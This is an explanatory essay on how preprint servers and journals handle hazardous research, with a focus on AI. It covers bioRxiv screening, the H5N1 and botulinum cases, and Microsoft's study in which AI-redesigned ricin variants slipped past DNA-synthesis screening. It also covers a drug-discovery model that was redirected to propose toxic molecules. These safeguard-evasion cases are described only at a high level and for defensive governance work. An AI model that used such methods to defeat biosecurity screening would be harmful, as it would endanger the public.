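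Sever also supported releasing risky work in stages. He borrowed the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" from the protection of research participants' data, and pointed out that authors can publish something and then decide step by step how much more to reveal. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this suits every product. He said people either have access to a system for designing biological molecules or they don't, and once anyone has it, the developer can no longer control it. His objection seems right for open model weights but weaker for papers, because authors can release a finding, a method and a data set separately.

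Sever agreed with Valda Vinson of *Science* that risk analysis should begin well before a paper reaches a journal or even a preprint server, ideally with funders and researchers. Vinson had also suggested that servers could put more emphasis on risk and decide whether a paper needs further assessment before they post it. The two proposals are compatible, because if authors submitted a risk assessment, an Affiliate could check it instead of having to produce one in a day. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, similarly proposed that researchers could register a risk analysis with a preprint server and get academic credit for it.

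Gibson described another practice the servers could copy. Dryad's curators check every data set for sensitive content, and when they decide not to publish one, they refer the authors to repositories that control access more tightly. For a hazardous AI paper, such a referral would be more useful than advice to try a journal.

### An AI-designed virus on bioRxiv

In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted a bioRxiv preprint on using AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team used models from the Evo family, which includes Evo 2, and built working viruses from some of the designs.

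Evo's developers took the main precaution before anyone wrote the paper, by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, animals and plants) out of the training data. This exclusion makes the models worse at designing viruses that could infect people, and it applies to everyone who uses the models as released, whatever an editor or screener later decides about one paper.

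bioRxiv screens every submission, so its staff and an Affiliate presumably considered the manuscript, but the published procedure does not include telling readers what they concluded. Under that procedure, staff would see a research article with new data, and an Affiliate would readily agree that it was biology. When considering harm, most biologists would probably approve the paper because the viruses infect only bacteria, and the evidence about these particular viruses would support that decision.

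The more serious hazard is that other people could adapt the method. The preprint shows that designing a whole genome this way can work, and a group with the right data could train a similar model further on viruses that infect animals. To weigh that risk, an Affiliate would have to know how hard the retraining is, how effective the exclusion of data is as a safeguard, and how much the paper adds to what is already public. Few biologists who run their own laboratories could answer those questions, and answering them is a lot to ask of a volunteer with other preprints waiting. Refusing the preprint would have achieved little by itself, because Evo 2 and its code were already available.

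The procedure would probably have worked much better if the same team had designed a virus that infects people. Almost any biologist would flag such a paper, and bioRxiv could hold it while consulting outside advisers. The server would probably refuse to post it and advise the team to go through peer review. The team could then try arXiv, which also accepts quantitative biology.

### Refused as "not within scope"

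bioRxiv can also err by refusing too much, and authors may have trouble finding out why. An economist tells of one such case in wyclif, in *bioRxiv wouldn't host our paper on natural selection, why not?*. He and the geneticist Abdel Abdellaoui had studied polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Their paper reported evidence of natural selection in modern societies, concentrated among people with low incomes or less education and among single mothers.

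bioRxiv declined it as "not within scope". The authors replied that the server already hosted many papers on very similar topics, some of them using the same British health database. bioRxiv looked again and refused again. Only after the economist asked for reasons, and did "some nudging", did he get a fuller answer. The first point was that the paper gave a biological interpretation to variables, such as earnings and education, that social scientists define. The second was that hosting it on a biology server would imply accepting that interpretation.

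The second reason is hard to reconcile with bioRxiv's disclaimer, which the economist quotes, that posting a paper implies no endorsement of its conclusions. He suspected that the screeners found the results politically unwelcome, but said he couldn't be sure and hoped he was wrong. This is only his side of the story, and one could reasonably argue that a paper about income and schooling belongs on a social-science server. But bioRxiv's staff can escalate a paper because of its subject or because it might hurt the public, and an author told only that a paper is "not within scope" can't tell whether worries about harm played any part.

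That ambiguity would do more damage with a truly hazardous manuscript. If bioRxiv refused a paper on an AI model for designing toxins and told the authors only that it was out of scope, they would learn nothing about the danger. They would naturally look for a server with a different scope, just as the economist put his paper on RePEc, a network of economics archives. They might post the same dangerous appendix there in good faith. "Better disseminated after peer review" is a better message because authors could at least infer a concern about harm, though they could also read it as a comment on quality.

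Outsiders would need to see refusals sorted by their real reasons to judge whether bioRxiv refuses too many harmless papers or is politically biased. If bioRxiv labels some hazard refusals as out of scope, even an accurate count of each label would be misleading.

Fully explaining a rejection in a private letter carries little risk of pointing anyone to the dangerous part of a paper, because the authors already know what they wrote. bioRxiv could tell them that it had declined the paper over possible misuse, and name the section concerned, without informing anyone else. The remaining risk is that an angry author publishes the letter, as this economist published the gist of his, and draws attention to a hazardous paper. That risk is a good reason to keep the explanation short, but it doesn't justify giving a different reason for the rejection.

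## How journals review a manuscript for dual use

When bioRxiv declines a worrying paper as "better disseminated after peer review", it assumes that journals can judge whether the paper is dangerous. Leading journals promised in 2003 to try to make that judgment.

### The promise of 2003

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The next year another team compared the smallpox virus with the milder virus used in vaccines. Some scientists thought such papers helped people understand and treat disease, while others feared that they gave terrorists a "roadmap", according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The anthrax letters of late 2001 made the debate urgent, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) pressed for a meeting about it.

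Editors, scientists and government officials met in Washington on 10 January 2003, and five weeks later they released the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* (the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), an official from the White House science office, and the lead author of the smallpox paper. All three journals printed the statement. *PNAS* gave it the heading *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (2003), which fairly represents most signatories' views.

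The editors committed to publishing good research in enough detail for others to repeat it. They also agreed to deal responsibly with security problems in submitted papers and to get better at spotting them, and those whose journals had no procedure for reviewing such papers promised to adopt one. If an editor concluded that publication would do more harm than good, "the paper should be modified, or not be published."

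The first and last of these commitments conflict, because an editor who removes part of a method to make a paper safer also makes the work harder to repeat. The statement gives no rule for choosing between them. Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". In the title of a reply printed in *PNAS* the same year, S. Falkow complained that the statement "fails to provide necessary guidelines". The complaint still held in 2017, when the National Academies committee found no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper. EBRC (2022), a consortium of engineering biologists, called the weighing of risks against benefits "difficult and often subjective" and said that few had adopted a process for it.

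The signatories also acknowledged that scientific information spreads through seminars, meetings and "electronic posting". They proposed only that journals and scientific societies encourage researchers to communicate responsibly. That may have seemed enough for biology in 2003, a decade before bioRxiv launched. AI papers now spread mainly by electronic posting, and journals accept this. PNAS, for example, told authors in 2020 that posting a manuscript on arXiv or bioRxiv would not affect its chances.

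Some years later, most journals had done little to keep the promise. David Resnik and colleagues at a US environmental health institute wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the dual-use problem, reports that 12 of those (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. Nine had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The journals that didn't reply were probably no better prepared.

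### Who has to raise the alarm

Few journals use every step of the procedure that editors have worked out since 2003. Put together from several journals' rules, it runs like this:

1. The authors declare, on a form or in a cover letter, whether someone could misuse their work.
2. Reviewers report any danger they notice while they assess the science, sometimes by ticking a box.
3. The editor handling the paper decides whether there are grounds for concern.
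4. If there are, the managing editor and the editor-in-chief join the discussion.
5. They may consult outside specialists, including security experts.
6. They publish the paper as it stands, publish it without the harmful details, publish it with a commentary that puts it in context, or reject it.

The handling editor normally reads a paper before choosing reviewers, so steps 2 and 3 often happen in reverse order. The later steps matter only if someone has noticed a problem, and journals disagree about who is responsible for noticing it.

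The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) compared journals' dual-use policies in an online survey, which its working group described as "anecdotal, not systematic" ahead of fuller interviews. According to the NSABB (2010) slides, *Science* required authors and reviewers to alert the editors to any dual-use potential. *Nature* relied on its editors, who took expert advice if needed, and did not ask authors or reviewers to look for dual-use problems.

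Authors know better than anyone what their method can do, and a form makes them think about misuse at least once, but they also have the most to lose from reporting a risk. Reviewers have the technical knowledge and no stake in the paper, but they may be checking the statistics and not thinking about misuse. An editor sees hundreds of manuscripts and can apply a fairly consistent standard. If a journal relies on editors alone, though, a paper goes through unexamined when its one reader doesn't recognize the danger, which can happen, as the case of the editor who had never heard of dual use shows.

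The choice matters more for AI papers than for virology. An editor trained in biology, like bioRxiv's Affiliates, may not realize that a model released with a paper can do much more than the examples in the text show. The authors would know, and a reviewer who builds such models often would too. *Science*'s arrangement therefore looks better suited to AI manuscripts, provided that authors answer honestly and the form mentions their kind of work.

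The evidence doesn't show which arrangement catches more dangerous papers. By October 2010, the NSABB working group had talked to only three publishers or journals. It reported that "different models are working" and that there were few instances of concern, but almost any model will seem to work if dangerous papers rarely arrive or if nobody recognizes them.

Policies did not always cover all of a publisher's journals. *Nature*'s policy applied only to journals with "Nature" in the title, and *Science*'s did not cover the other journals published by its owner, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Authors rejected by either could have sent the paper to a sister journal with no policy.

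### The rules now, and whether they mention AI

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has a general policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern*. As of February 2026, it covered manuscripts with information that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, safety or security, to crops and animals, or to the environment. Editors may take expert advice and may send a paper for peer review to assess the risk of misuse. They decline a paper if the risk outweighs the benefit, and can correct, retract or remove it after publication.

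Springer Nature now also expects authors to say whether any dual-use regulation applies to their work and, if one does, to name the authority that approved the work and give the reference number. *Nature* did not expect this in 2010. For biologists this is a sensible check that an editor can do in a minute. It does nothing for most AI papers because the biosecurity rules don't cover them, and researchers who build a hacking agent can leave out the statement and still comply.

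The policy gives biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats as examples of dual-use concerns, and doesn't mention AI or cyberattacks. The list is open-ended, though, and "safety or security" is broad enough that an editor could rely on it to refuse a paper on a hacking agent or a model that designs toxins. An editor who hadn't already thought of those risks would find nothing in the policy to suggest them. Springer Nature's rules on AI tend to treat it as a writing tool. In 2024 the policy index of its imprint Palgrave listed AI authorship and AI-generated images under "Artificial Intelligence", and dual use under a separate heading on ethics and biosecurity.

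PLOS, the nonprofit publisher of *PLOS ONE* and *PLOS Computational Biology*, also treats dual use and AI separately. The August 2026 version of its *Publication ethics for editorial board members* lists dual-use research among the common problems editors may meet, along with plagiarism and fake reviewers, and defines it in one line as a risk that others could misuse the study for harmful purposes. The definition mentions no organism or laboratory, so it fits an AI paper better than most biosecurity definitions do. The guidance on AI is about authors who don't declare that they used a chatbot and reviewers who upload manuscripts to one.

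PLOS tells editors who notice a problem to pause peer review and contact the journal office, and a specialist ethics team then takes over. A volunteer editor only has to decide whether to send an email, not whether a paper is too dangerous to publish, and people are more likely to act on a vague worry when it is that easy. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* had a heading on biosecurity and dual use as early as 2017, so editors have had years to become familiar with the category.

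In January 2011, *Science* and *PNAS* required authors to identify their own work as possible dual-use research of concern. *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, by *PNAS* managing editor Daniel Salsbury in *Science Editor*, reports on a meeting that month where editors compared policies. The table lists these arrangements with the date each was in effect.

| Journal or publisher | As of | Who must raise a concern |
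|---|---|---|
| *Science* | 2010 | Authors and reviewers |
| *Nature* journals | 2010 | Editors |
| *PNAS* | 2011 | Authors |
| Springer Nature | February 2026 | Authors, where a regulation applies to their study |
| PLOS | August 2026 | Editors, who pause the review |

Editors can act without a rule that names AI, and those at *Science* and *Nature Machine Intelligence* have already handled AI papers with obvious potential for misuse. But publishers know there is a gap. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher together on 30 September 2025. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they discussed how AI, researchers' lack of awareness of the issue, and definitions that differ between journals make review harder. The conclusions call for more expertise in emerging fields and better handling of sensitive data and code.

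They also call for journals to assess risk in more similar ways. In 2011, the editors in Salsbury's report agreed almost unanimously that a single policy for all journals would be problematic. If opinion has shifted, authors would find it harder to find a lenient journal, though the meeting report still describes other publication routes as a vulnerability.

### The microbiology society's figures

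ASM relies on software, staff, authors, reviewers and editors to identify dual-use concerns, and it has described its review in more detail than most publishers.

*Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues, 2015) describes a process of screening, discussion and decision. Authors declare possible dual-use content in the cover letter, and staff check the manuscript against the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. Referees can also alert the editor by ticking boxes on the society's review forms.

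*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study of ASM's 16 journals, found that software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents. People also go through a set of questions about the manuscript's dual-use potential. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief, and may go on to a committee that is well suited to judge work on dangerous viruses because it includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board.

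In March 2017 ASM gave the National Academies committee figures for nine of its journals. Each year about 0.04 percent of submissions mentioned an agent covered by the dual-use policy, and the journals rejected no submissions solely over dual use. The 0.04 percent figure looks low for journals that regularly publish on anthrax and plague, so it may count only papers that staff flagged. The figures don't show how many manuscripts authors changed at an editor's request.

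The record was the same in 2023, when Gordon and colleagues reported that ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some alongside editorials. Michael Imperiale mentioned in 2025 that the society has asked authors for changes, but these may not have removed much. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 2018 article on dual-use research, editors handling papers on making viruses more dangerous "almost always opted for full publication", typically after asking for more detail on safety and security measures, and often with an editorial on the scientific value of the work. Such review adds material to the paper without removing the hazardous part.

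A record without refusals could mean that dangerous manuscripts are very rare, that authors and their institutions deal with them earlier, or that the threshold for refusal is so high that almost no paper meets it. The figures fit all three explanations, but they do show that thorough screening need not lead to the large number of rejections many authors fear.

The American Society for Microbiology's biosecurity screening would probably work badly on AI manuscripts. Its *Editor Checklist* of July 2022 has eight biosecurity questions. One concerns select agents, and the other seven all start "Do experiments in the manuscript", followed by an outcome such as greater virulence, resistance to a useful drug or a wider range of hosts. If a paper described a model that writes viral genomes but included no laboratory work, an editor could truthfully answer "no" to all seven. Another question on the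 checklist covers computer code, but it is there to make sure that the authors have said where readers can get the code.

The keyword search would also be hard to apply to AI manuscripts. It takes little effort and works reliably for pathogens because the dangerous ones are few and have names. An AI paper can be hazardous without containing any rare word, and terms that attackers use, such as "exploit", are just as common in papers by defenders.

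### H5N1: advice reversed

In 2011 two teams working separately found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at an influenza conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Anyone who might misuse the work could therefore have learned that it was possible before either journal published its paper.

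The editors recognized the risk and asked the advisory board for its opinion. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the likely benefits, such as help with vaccines or with monitoring birds for dangerous mutations, didn't justify the security risk. The board also worried, though less at first, about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. It wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the mutations and the experimental details that would let others copy the work.

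A few months later the board reversed its advice. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, some of whom had served on the board, explain why in the editorial *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013). Officials told the board that redaction wasn't feasible. Among other obstacles, export-control rules, which restrict sending sensitive technical information abroad, meant that the journals had to publish all of the methods and results or none. The board then voted on revised manuscripts that included all the genetic data. It backed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers came out in 2012.

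Review delayed the papers by months, and the board asked the authors to add text on their aims, the public-health benefits and their safety precautions. But the published papers include the mutations that the board had unanimously wanted to withhold. The board's reversal is weak evidence that its original advice was wrong, because its preferred option had become unavailable for mainly legal reasons and six members still voted against one of the papers.

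The US rule left little room for a compromise. Under a 1985 Reagan administration directive, the government either classifies fundamental research or lets it circulate freely. Classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the teams had done it in unclassified laboratories. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, had defended the rule in 2005, writing that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold a paper merely because they found it sensitive.

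The board recommended publishing a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus with some changes to the text, and *Science* published it without those changes. The paper was one of six manuscripts that the board reviewed between 2005 and 2012, and journals eventually published all six.

A more useful precedent for AI is another 2005 paper, which the board didn't review. It presented a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the food supply and involved no laboratory work. *PNAS* had already accepted it and sent proofs to reporters when a senior US health official wrote to object. The journal delayed publication while its representatives met government officials. The Academy's council then published the accepted version unchanged, with a commentary by Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president. Reporters already had the whole paper by the time of the objection, and refusing to publish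 it might have drawn more attention to the method than publishing it did.

### The sequence that stayed out of print

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers with sensitive information left out, as the board had wanted for H5N1. Researchers at California's health department had found a bacterium that seemed to make a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and existing antitoxins didn't appear to neutralize it. The journal normally required authors to deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but it waived the requirement and withheld the sequence, which a skilled person could have used to make the toxin.

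The authors raised the danger themselves and asked to withhold the sequence. They consulted members of the government, but the advisory board had no part in the decision. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons, and they praised the decision as responsible. They expected the secrecy to be temporary because someone would probably develop an antitoxin fairly soon.

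They also set out the objections. Without a study's data, other scientists can't repeat it and readers can't check that its conclusions are supported. Openness is a scientific tradition partly because results can turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. The editorial left open who should be allowed to see the sequence and how long others should wait, both questions about tiered access. The authors also knew of no formal check that the arrangement complied with export rules, which had stopped redaction of the H5N1 papers. That suggests the rules were less of a barrier in practice than the board had heard, although it may only mean that no official looked.

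The journal withheld the sequence on the ground that no countermeasure existed, but later work showed that available antitoxins could block the toxin. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) raises the possibility that the decision increased the risk overall. It may have, because a laboratory without the sequence would have found it harder to test the claim or work on a treatment. But nobody could have been sure in 2013 whether existing antitoxins would work, and delaying publication by a year or two is a small harm compared with publishing the recipe for a poison with no antidote.

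The contrast with H5N1 suggests that an editor's ability to restrict a paper depends heavily on whether the authors want to withhold information. With the toxin, the authors wanted to withhold the data, and the journal only had to make an exception to its own rule. With H5N1, the pressure to withhold came from outside, after both teams had written full papers and one had announced its result. An AI laboratory that is worried about its own paper can expect journals to cooperate, but a journal has much less influence when the authors don't share its concern, particularly if the preprint is already public.

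### After the rejection letter

Journals reject most papers for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence or a lack of novelty, and a few of those papers will also be hazardous. The NSABB survey found no journal with a policy for manuscripts that raise dual-use concerns but fail on scientific merit. Suppose a referee reports that a paper on an AI hacking agent has poor statistics and also contains a working attack on hospital software. The editor can reject it for the statistics without deciding what to do about the attack. The authors then improve the statistics and submit it to another journal, whose editor doesn't know about the earlier warning and may choose referees who don't notice the attack.

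A paper that one journal rejects as dangerous can also be published by another. A study of 127 editors-in-chief found none who had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. But Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, a 2015 letter responding to ASM's account of its process, recalled an editor at a 2008 meeting who had refused two. In one case the author would not make the changes the editor wanted, so she rejected the paper, and another journal published it.

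Editors discussed how to handle such papers at the 2011 meeting but made little progress. Many thought it inadvisable to contact an author's institution without evidence of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Science Editor left the decision on whether to warn another journal to be made case by case. Their caution is understandable, because a private warning between editors could harm an innocent author who would never learn of it. It would be safer to tell the authors in writing that the journal had a security concern and require them to disclose the letter when they submit elsewhere. This would depend on their honesty, as the existing declarations do.

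Partly for these reasons, editors have long wanted others to share the work. At the 2008 meeting they said they were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the funding stage onward. By 2015 Nightingale thought that new US government rules had substantially strengthened this early review, but the rules covered only 15 pathogens and toxins. AI papers have no equivalent, apart from whatever internal review the laboratory chooses to do. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) proposes that institutions and journals review high-consequence methods before authors formally submit them, and that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for redacting or delaying details. Under this proposal, journals would still rely on authors to come forward.

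### "Only very rarely"

In its editorial policy, Springer Nature anticipates that the risks will outweigh the benefits "only very rarely" for a paper that is otherwise fit to publish. It cites a widespread view that openness in science helps to alert society to threats and to defend against them. The 2003 signatories had said much the same about open publication and the fight against terrorism.

This is almost certainly right as a forecast, given ASM's figures, but it becomes a problem if editors treat it as a standard of proof. A referee with a serious but uncertain worry would then have to overcome a presumption that the paper is harmless. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) argues that risks and benefits have been weighed unevenly in this way, because critics have to substantiate the risks of research while everyone assumes its benefits. It contrasts this with US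 security policy after September 2001, when officials took sweeping measures against attacks that were no easier to predict.

Timing adds to the imbalance. By the time an editor weighs the risk, the research is finished, the referees may have recommended publication, and the authors' careers may depend on the outcome. The National Academies committee thought this strongly discouraged restrictions at the publication stage.

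Still, the editors' reason for openness is good, and it applies better to some AI papers than to much of biology. A company has to know about a weakness in its chatbot to repair it, and people who run hospital software need to know that it can be attacked. But a paper can give that warning without including the working attack. The botulinum papers alerted doctors to an apparently new toxin and left out its sequence, so the kind of openness Springer Nature defends is compatible with a good deal of redaction.

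## What an editor can do with a hazardous AI manuscript

An editor who thinks an AI manuscript could help someone cause harm has six main options, and can combine most of them.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Other scientists' ability to check and reuse the work | All control over misuse | The hazard is slight, or the details are already public |
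| Add a commentary | Readers' understanding of the risk | Little, though it can draw attention to the hazard | The finding is alarming but hard to use |
| Redact | The details an attacker would most want | Outsiders can't fully repeat the work | The danger is in a small part, and the conclusions make sense without it |
| Tiered access | The same details, while vetted scientists can still check them | Money, staff time and unequal access | Defenders need the details too |
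| Delay | People at risk until a fix exists | Time, and sometimes credit for the discovery | Somebody can build a fix and is willing to |
| Refuse | Little, if the authors can publish elsewhere | The harmless parts of the paper as well | The paper isn't public yet, and little of use would remain without the hazardous part |

### Matching the option to the hazard

The best option depends mostly on which part of the work is dangerous and on whether anyone can fix the weakness it reveals. If a manuscript describes an attack on a chatbot, the editor can wait for the developer's fix and then publish nearly everything. If it describes a hacking agent, the editor can publish the paper while the authors share the code only with vetted defenders. For a model that designs viral genomes, editing the text hardly changes the risk, so the editor has to ask who will get the weights. None of the options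 suits a paper on a cheaper way to train models, because the idea itself is the hazard and redaction would leave nothing worth printing. An editor will almost certainly publish that paper in full.

Editors usually have to decide without knowing how dangerous the work is. Lynda Stuart suggested at the National Academies workshop that editors could consider what a design is supposed to do and how easily and accurately a laboratory could make it. Both are hard to judge from a manuscript, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out that nobody can build suspected toxins to test whether they would make good weapons.

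An editor does well to prefer reversible options, such as withholding a file that the journal could release later. Publication can't be undone, and rejection is nearly as final because the editor has no further say once the authors go elsewhere.

Journals already excuse some authors from sharing data or code, and Valda Vinson of *Science* listed the usual grounds at the same workshop. One is privacy, which covers endangered species as well as patients, since a data set that gives a species' location can put it at risk. Another is intellectual property, though journals often reject that claim, and when they do let authors keep code private, they generally still publish the data.

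When a company withholds an AI paper's code as hazardous, it also keeps the code from competitors, so safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart. An editor could ask the company to explain the hazard in writing and to say whether it would give the code to vetted researchers. A company with a mainly commercial motive would probably resist the second request.

Some safeguards are no longer practical by the time a manuscript arrives. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3. According to the National Academies proceedings, the model remained largely useful but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would thrive, which matters to vaccine developers. An editor who requested the same precaution after submission would be asking the authors to retrain the model.

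### A gap in DNA screening

The fullest example of an editor and authors working through these options involves a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences, mainly by checking for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023, while preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that the screening software would no longer detect it.

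Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin. The DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies ran them through their screening software, which missed them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. In the Microsoft Research podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), Horvitz, one of the authors, recalled that a White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using security engineers' term for a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

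The authors told people who could help fix the flaw and kept it from everyone else, as engineers do with such flaws. In deciding whom they could safely tell, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. "There's no point in trying to erect a door behind them," he said in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

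According to Wittmann, the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. To find out whether the patches worked for anything except ricin, the team extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* gives a total of more than 75,000 variants. Around July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 companies and organizations, and pointed them to the updated software. Horvitz says the confidential work lasted ten months.

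In December 2024, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues made the finding public in a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They reported that not all the screening tools had reliably detected the redesigned sequences. After the patches, the tools caught on average 97 percent of the variants that were most likely, according to computer predictions, to work like the original protein.

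Later laboratory work suggests that the danger may have been smaller than the team feared in 2023. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite experiments with harmless proteins as evidence that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that keep their function and escape the patched software. As with the botulinum toxin, nobody could have known this at the time of the decision to keep quiet.

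Delay suited this study because a limited number of companies used the flawed software, a trade group could reach many of them at once, and engineers could repair the weakness quickly. Few AI papers meet these conditions.

The delay also continued well after the repair. About fifteen months passed between the consortium's briefing and the *Science* paper. Some of that was ordinary peer review, but Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to put in the paper and how to release it. He hoped other teams would now need less time because they had an example to follow.

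### Three tiers of access

The *Science* paper doesn't include everything the team produced. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the rest and decides who may have it. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the paper's authors. In the podcast she described three tiers of withheld material:

1. The redesigned protein sequences.
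2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software flagged.
3. The code that produced them.

The authors sorted the material by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. They compared each item with what such a person could already get, and withheld only material that seemed to add something. According to Alexanian, a list of sequences would save an attacker some work, and the screening results would save quite a bit more.

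*When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a Microsoft Research post by Horvitz, describes how researchers get access. They apply to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants receive the material only after signing an agreement suited to the tier, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.

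Alexanian said the process starts with what should disqualify an applicant, because the authors think most applicants with a reason to see the data should get it. Applicants without a recognizable institution can explain why they lack one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply, which is more than arXiv does for authors whose papers it declines.

Under the scheme, the authors can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and for handling requests indefinitely. This arrangement was modeled on a long-running study of AI at Stanford University, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does.

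Horvitz wrote that, to the authors' knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The claim is plausible but narrow, since scientists have long put sensitive data, such as patient records, in repositories that control access, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had withheld the botulinum sequence twelve years earlier. The new element seems to be that an outside body will vet requests for hazardous material under published terms, with funding to continue.

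### What *Science* changed

The authors had designed their restrictions before the journal's referees saw the manuscript. They had consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that people could build on the work, and others wanted restraint. The authors compromised by submitting a manuscript that left out the more sensitive details and explained why.

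The referees asked for some of those details. Horvitz said this request prompted the authors to think of a permanent gatekeeper. They took the idea to IBBIS and developed it with Alexanian's team, and *Science* accepted the arrangement. The journal's review led the authors to disclose more than they had planned.

Alexanian said that anyone comparing the December 2024 preprint with the October 2025 paper would see that "a lot of information got added back in." The early ricin study, which the team had shown only to a few trusted contacts, is now in the paper's appendix. The redesigned sequences, the screening results for each of them and the code were not made public.

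Alexanian gave a good reason for the additions. People who signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told her they found the work more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity, which often contain little data because their authors fear information hazards. Withholding everything sensitive can leave readers, including the officials who would have to act, with only the authors' word that a risk is real.

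The editors of *Science* also agreed that the data could be available by request to IBBIS instead of being published. The authors couldn't have arranged this without the journal, and Horvitz thanked Vinson, among others, for making it possible. If the editors had refused, other authors would have had less reason to expect that a paper with withheld data could pass peer review.

But the case shows little about whether a journal can stop a hazard, because the authors wanted the restrictions, as with the botulinum papers. The preprint had also been public for ten months. If the authors had posted the sequences and code with it, *Science* could only have kept the material out of its own pages. An editor has no easy way to make authors who see no problem pay for someone to control access.

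Wittmann and colleagues used the scheme again for their 2026 study in *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*, leaving the supplementary data with IBBIS. They had tested the patched software on a harder version of the same test, with 5,505 redesigned proteins of concern and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Most of the team also wrote the *Science* paper, so this second use doesn't yet show that unconnected teams will adopt the scheme.

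The 2026 paper also refers to the companies behind the tools by number, which keeps readers from learning whose software performed worst. This redaction is easy to make, but it also keeps DNA companies from learning which tools to avoid. The authors themselves point out that the variation between tools is a risk for DNA companies choosing which to buy.

The repeat test shows that a fix may be temporary. Diggans wanted studies like this one every six months, because the design tools in the original project were already two years old when the paper came out. An editor who delays a paper until a patch exists should still ask whether the withheld details would help someone defeat the next version.

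### Forty thousand toxic molecules

*Nature Machine Intelligence* handled a similar problem differently in March 2022, when it published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a comment article by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company whose model proposes possible drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. They had the model look for toxic molecules instead, for a Swiss conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

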